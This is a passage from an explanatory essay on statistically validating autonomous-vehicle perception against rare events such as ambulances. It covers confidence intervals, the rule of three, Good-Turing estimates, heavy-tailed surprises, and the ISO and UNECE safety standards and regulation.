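where $B$ is the share of real use that falls in situations with too few training examples, by whatever minimum the developer chooses. If $B$ is 1%, and the model is right 96% of the time in well-covered situations and 20% of the time in the others, its overall accuracy is 95.2%. Raising the 20% to 90% would bring the total only to 95.9%. A developer who is judged on the total could gain as much by improving the common situations by 0.7 points, which may be a lot easier.

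### Six ambulances out of seven

A separate score for ambulances is reliable only if the test set contains enough of them. Aurora's test set probably contained about seven. If a detector finds six of them, its measured recall is 86%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 42% to nearly 100%.

The lower end of the interval is the recall at which a detector would have a 2.5% chance of finding six or more out of seven ambulances. The upper end, 99.6%, is the recall at which it would have a 2.5% chance of missing at least one. So the test can't distinguish a detector that misses more than half of all ambulances from one that misses almost none. If the detector finds 60 out of 70, the interval narrows to between 75% and 93%, and if it finds 600 out of 700, to between 83% and 88%.

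Extra images of the same seven ambulances don't help much. A detector that misses an ambulance in one frame will often miss it in the next, so 250 frames of seven vehicles amount to far fewer than 250 independent trials. An evaluator who treats the frames as independent will get a confidence interval that is too narrow.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A detector that finds every ambulance in a test still has some unknown miss rate $p$. The chance of no miss in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the rule of three:

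$$p \lesssim \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 ambulances without a miss, a developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 ambulances. (The approximation is poor for very small tests. For seven out of seven, the exact limit is 35%, while the rule gives 43%.)

By the same arithmetic, proving safety by driving is very slow. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, takes one critical mishap per 100 million miles as an example and recommends testing for three to ten times that distance. He compares the upper figure, a billion miles, to about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Waymo's fleet, which was covering two million miles a week in autumn 2025, would need nearly ten years to drive that far. Strictly, the count starts again whenever the software changes, since the old miles tested a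 different system.

The rule can also be used in reverse to plan data collection. To have a 95% chance of recording at least one example of a situation that makes up one in 10,000 traffic scenarios, a company needs about 30,000 scenarios. To have the same chance of recording every one of 100 such situations, it needs about 76,000. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses a similar calculation for motorway driving. The paper adds a hypothetical undiscovered category to the known ones and calculates how many scenarios it would take to record all of them at least once. One example is enough to add a situation to a list, but training a system on it takes far more.

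### Estimating what is missing from the log

These calculations require a guess about how rare the missing situations are. The Good-Turing estimate needs only the log itself. If $n$ is the number of logged events and $f_1$ the number whose kind occurs exactly once in the log, then

$$P(\text{next event is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 400 of them are of a kind it has met only once, the next unusual event has about a 4% chance of being of a kind that isn't in the log. This is because an event picked at random from the log has a 4% chance of being one of those 400, which have no match among the other 9,999, and the next event on the road should have about the same chance of having no match.

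The result depends on how narrowly kinds are defined. The log probably covers "ambulance" as a single kind, but if kinds are as narrow as "ambulance at night in rain, seen from behind", many events become the only example of their kind and the estimate rises. In 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn on the body, Pal and colleagues show the number of kinds growing from 14 activities to 44 combinations of activity and sensor angle, and to 78 once the intensity of movement is included.

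With a still finer division, they found that about 95% of use fell into combinations with fewer than five examples. They found the same figure in a small hospital database and take this as a sign that the problem is general. The figure may mostly reflect the size of the samples, because sorting 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis will leave most diagnoses with fewer than five patients. Their experiments also use each combination's share of the sample as its probability. Anything absent from the sample then has a probability of zero, so the experiments don't test the Good-Turing estimate itself.

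The measured coverage of driving data also depends on how finely situations are divided into classes. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 segments of simulated driving, about 1,104 hours. The segments covered 97% of one coarse list of situations, with a single class missing. When the same segments were classified using every feature at once, 3,702 classes had no example.

### Why the estimate fails in a new city

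Good-Turing assumes that logged and future events are independent draws from the same distribution, so next year's driving has to resemble last year's. A company that logged its 10,000 events in Texas can't apply the 4% estimate when it opens in Tokyo. Nearly every ambulance, fire engine and police car there will be of a kind missing from the log, and the estimate won't reflect this because it was calculated only from events in Texas. The company would have to start a new count in Tokyo, preferably with a person driving.

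Smaller changes, such as a service repainting its ambulances or the first snowfall since the fleet arrived, can have the same effect to a lesser degree. Events also come in clusters. One flood can add 50 flooded lanes to the log in a day, which raises $n$ without adding any kind of event that occurs only once, so the estimate comes out too low.

The log also contains only events that a person or an automated system detected. If the software mistook an ambulance for a van and nothing happened as a result, the log may have no entry for it.

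### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the rarity of dangerous events harms training as well as testing. These events are so rare, and can occur in so many combinations of weather, road and behaviour, that most recordings contain almost no information about them. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from. An error may also matter only when the system gets several frames in a row wrong, which happens less often than getting a single frame wrong.

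Their mathematical argument concerns the gradient, the direction in which training changes the weights. The program estimates it from a batch of examples, so it varies by chance from batch to batch. Suppose that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average and only add noise. Under a further assumption about how the noise is spread, Liu and Feng prove that

$$\text{Var}_{\text{all examples}} \;\geq\; 10^{r}\,\text{Var}_{\text{rare events only}}, \qquad r = -\log_{10} P(\text{rare event}).$$

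For an event that makes up one example in a million, $r$ is 6. Training on all the data would need at least a million times as many examples to find the right direction equally reliably.

The proof is sound, but its main condition fits some tasks better than others. It holds in Liu and Feng's own example, training simulated cars to drive dangerously around the car under test, because uneventful driving teaches nothing there. A detector, however, probably learns something about ambulances from ordinary vans, such as what wheels and windscreens look like. Liu and Feng write that the condition need not hold exactly, but the further a task is from meeting it, the less the factor of a million applies.

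Liu and Feng write that imbalances in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to one, while existing methods can usually handle less than a thousand to one. The two figures seem to measure different things. The first appears to be about dangerous events per mile, and the second about the ratio between classes in training data, such as ambulances to cars. For the first, they cite Kalra and Paddock's study of how many miles of driving it would take to demonstrate that a car is reliable. For the second, they cite a survey of class imbalance.

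The figure of one thousand roughly agrees with the results on nuScenes, where the class imbalance is somewhat higher and even the best detectors still perform poorly on rare classes.

### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

Liu and Feng hold that it doesn't matter whether the distribution of dangerous events has a long tail, only that the events are rare. Koopman's argument depends on the shape of the tail. He compares two imaginary worlds in which a test fleet meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and so 1,000 times in a billion miles of testing:

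| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds met during testing | Practically all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles per surprise after fixing every kind met | Very many | 1.01 million |

Finding and fixing problems makes the car safer in the first world, but in the second, the developers fix about a thousand problems and the car is hardly any safer, because the next surprise will almost certainly be a new one.

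The Good-Turing estimate would be very different in the two worlds. In the first, hardly any of the 1,000 logged surprises would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate would be close to zero. In the second, about 990 would be, so the estimate would be about 99%. A company with a careful log could therefore find out which world it is in, at least for the places where its cars already drive. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in 2018, and outsiders can't answer that question without the companies' logs.

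Koopman sounds surer in a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He expects that the tail of rare cases will remain too heavy to cover by training in the foreseeable future, and that companies will need remote staff to handle the rest. He defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. This usefully corrects the habit of calling every embarrassing incident rare. But he adds that, equipment defects aside, any mistake a car makes is by definition an edge case. That would make missing data the cause of every software error, yet more recordings would not have changed Uber's practice of discarding an object's earlier positions.

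### How far a targeted search can help

Under either argument, developers can do more than wait for rare events to turn up. WildDash2 covers more rare classes than nuScenes with far fewer images, and in Waymo's experiment with large vehicles, hand-labelling a few well-chosen examples gave most of the benefit of labelling them all.

Simulation can also shorten the search. Liu and Feng's earlier method, dense reinforcement learning, trains the simulated traffic around a car to create dangerous situations and learns only from the critical moments. They report that this greatly reduces the variance of the gradient. They also mention shadow mode, proposed by Tesla, in which software compares what it would have done with what the human driver did and flags the differences, but they note that the literature gives no details.

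Koopman objects that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". This seems right for a simulator whose designers choose the objects. Dense reinforcement learning can find an unexpected sequence of manoeuvres, but it won't produce an ambulance livery that nobody has put into the simulator. Shadow mode can catch things nobody thought of if the human driver reacted to them.

Finding the examples may not be enough either. Koopman cites a Wired report from March 2026 about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end models are hard to correct with extra data, though he calls this speculation. But recognition may not have been the main fault, as Waymo's own account of the autumn 2025 violations suggests.

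Targeted collection also invalidates the Good-Turing estimate, because events that someone searched for are not random draws. A developer therefore needs a second set of recordings, chosen at random and kept out of training, to measure how much the targeted set has helped.

### What the standards ask for

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) divides driving scenarios into known and unknown ones, and each of these into hazardous and harmless. Smoke across a lane, for example, is an unknown hazardous scenario if no car has driven into it and no engineer has thought of it. Developers have to make the hazardous groups small enough. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that they do this by evaluating the risk of known scenarios explicitly and using statistical tests to show that the risk from unknown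 ones is sufficiently low. One common and deadly scenario can pose more risk than a thousand that hardly ever happen, so counting the scenarios in a group does not measure its risk.

ISO (2022) requires developers to produce validation test results and an evaluation of the remaining risk for unknown hazardous scenarios, but it gives no formula for how many such scenarios there are. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no metric for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. Finding enough of the unknown hazards may be too expensive if their distribution has a heavy tail. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that it could be economically infeasible even when all the evidence about the known hazards looks good.

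ISO's newer *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers trained models and their data. In the introduction, ISO concedes that it can't give detailed requirements that would achieve an acceptably low risk, because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast. Developers instead have to make a structured, evidence-backed case, called an assurance argument, that their own system is safe enough.

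According to Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, developers must define how they collect, check and maintain their datasets. They must look for gaps that could violate a safety requirement, find the causes, and plan countermeasures. They must also be able to trace each data requirement to a safety requirement for the system. UL, a safety-testing company, gives the example of a specification that omits a kind of animal, so the training set omits it too and the model misses it on the road. Under the document, developers would trace that failure back to the specification.

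### What vehicle regulation requires

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must run a safety management system and show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a companion regulation requires tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale.

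According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained when the drafts were nearly finished that they rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The manufacturer therefore has to argue how many ambulances are enough, and the authority has to judge that argument. Guidance on what evidence should count was still a draft when the forum voted, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that a revised version was due in September.

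According to the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, the regulation will apply only in countries that belong to the underlying agreement and do not object. The United States does not belong to the agreement, and NHTSA has mostly acted after something has gone wrong, through recalls, investigations and its letter of July 2026.

### Documented coverage and proven coverage

Hawkins's worked example, a detector for British traffic signs, shows what a developer can and can't establish by following the process. The detector must reach an mAP of at least 0.90 under four levels of rain, four of fog, four settings for glare, and three each for lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign. The training set has to include every combination of these conditions that can occur.

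The list has 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign in the data, that makes more than 74,000 cells for about 52,000 images, so many cells must be empty unless a large share of the combinations are impossible. The developers in the example find too few images with heavy rain and add artificial ones. They also find too few images of signs warning of particular wild animals, so they merge these signs into one class. The merge balances the class counts but adds no images of any animal sign.

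Even a table with no empty cells shows only that the data match the list. One of Koopman's examples is a stop sign on a pole held by a construction worker. A car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow", whereas at a fixed stop sign it should stop and then go. The list doesn't cover who is holding a sign, so a dataset could meet every requirement without including one held by a worker. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) adds that data can cover a situation and still lack important details. For example, a dataset might contain many ambulances at night but not record whether their lights were flashing.

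Documentation is still useful because it lets an outsider notice that animal signs are missing and raise an objection. But evidence about what the list omits has to come from unselected driving. A developer could draw recordings at random from the fleet's later driving in one city and have people who did not build the detector search them for ambulances, including any that the detector missed. If the detector missed none of 300 separate ambulances, its miss rate would probably be below 1% for that version of the software in that city.
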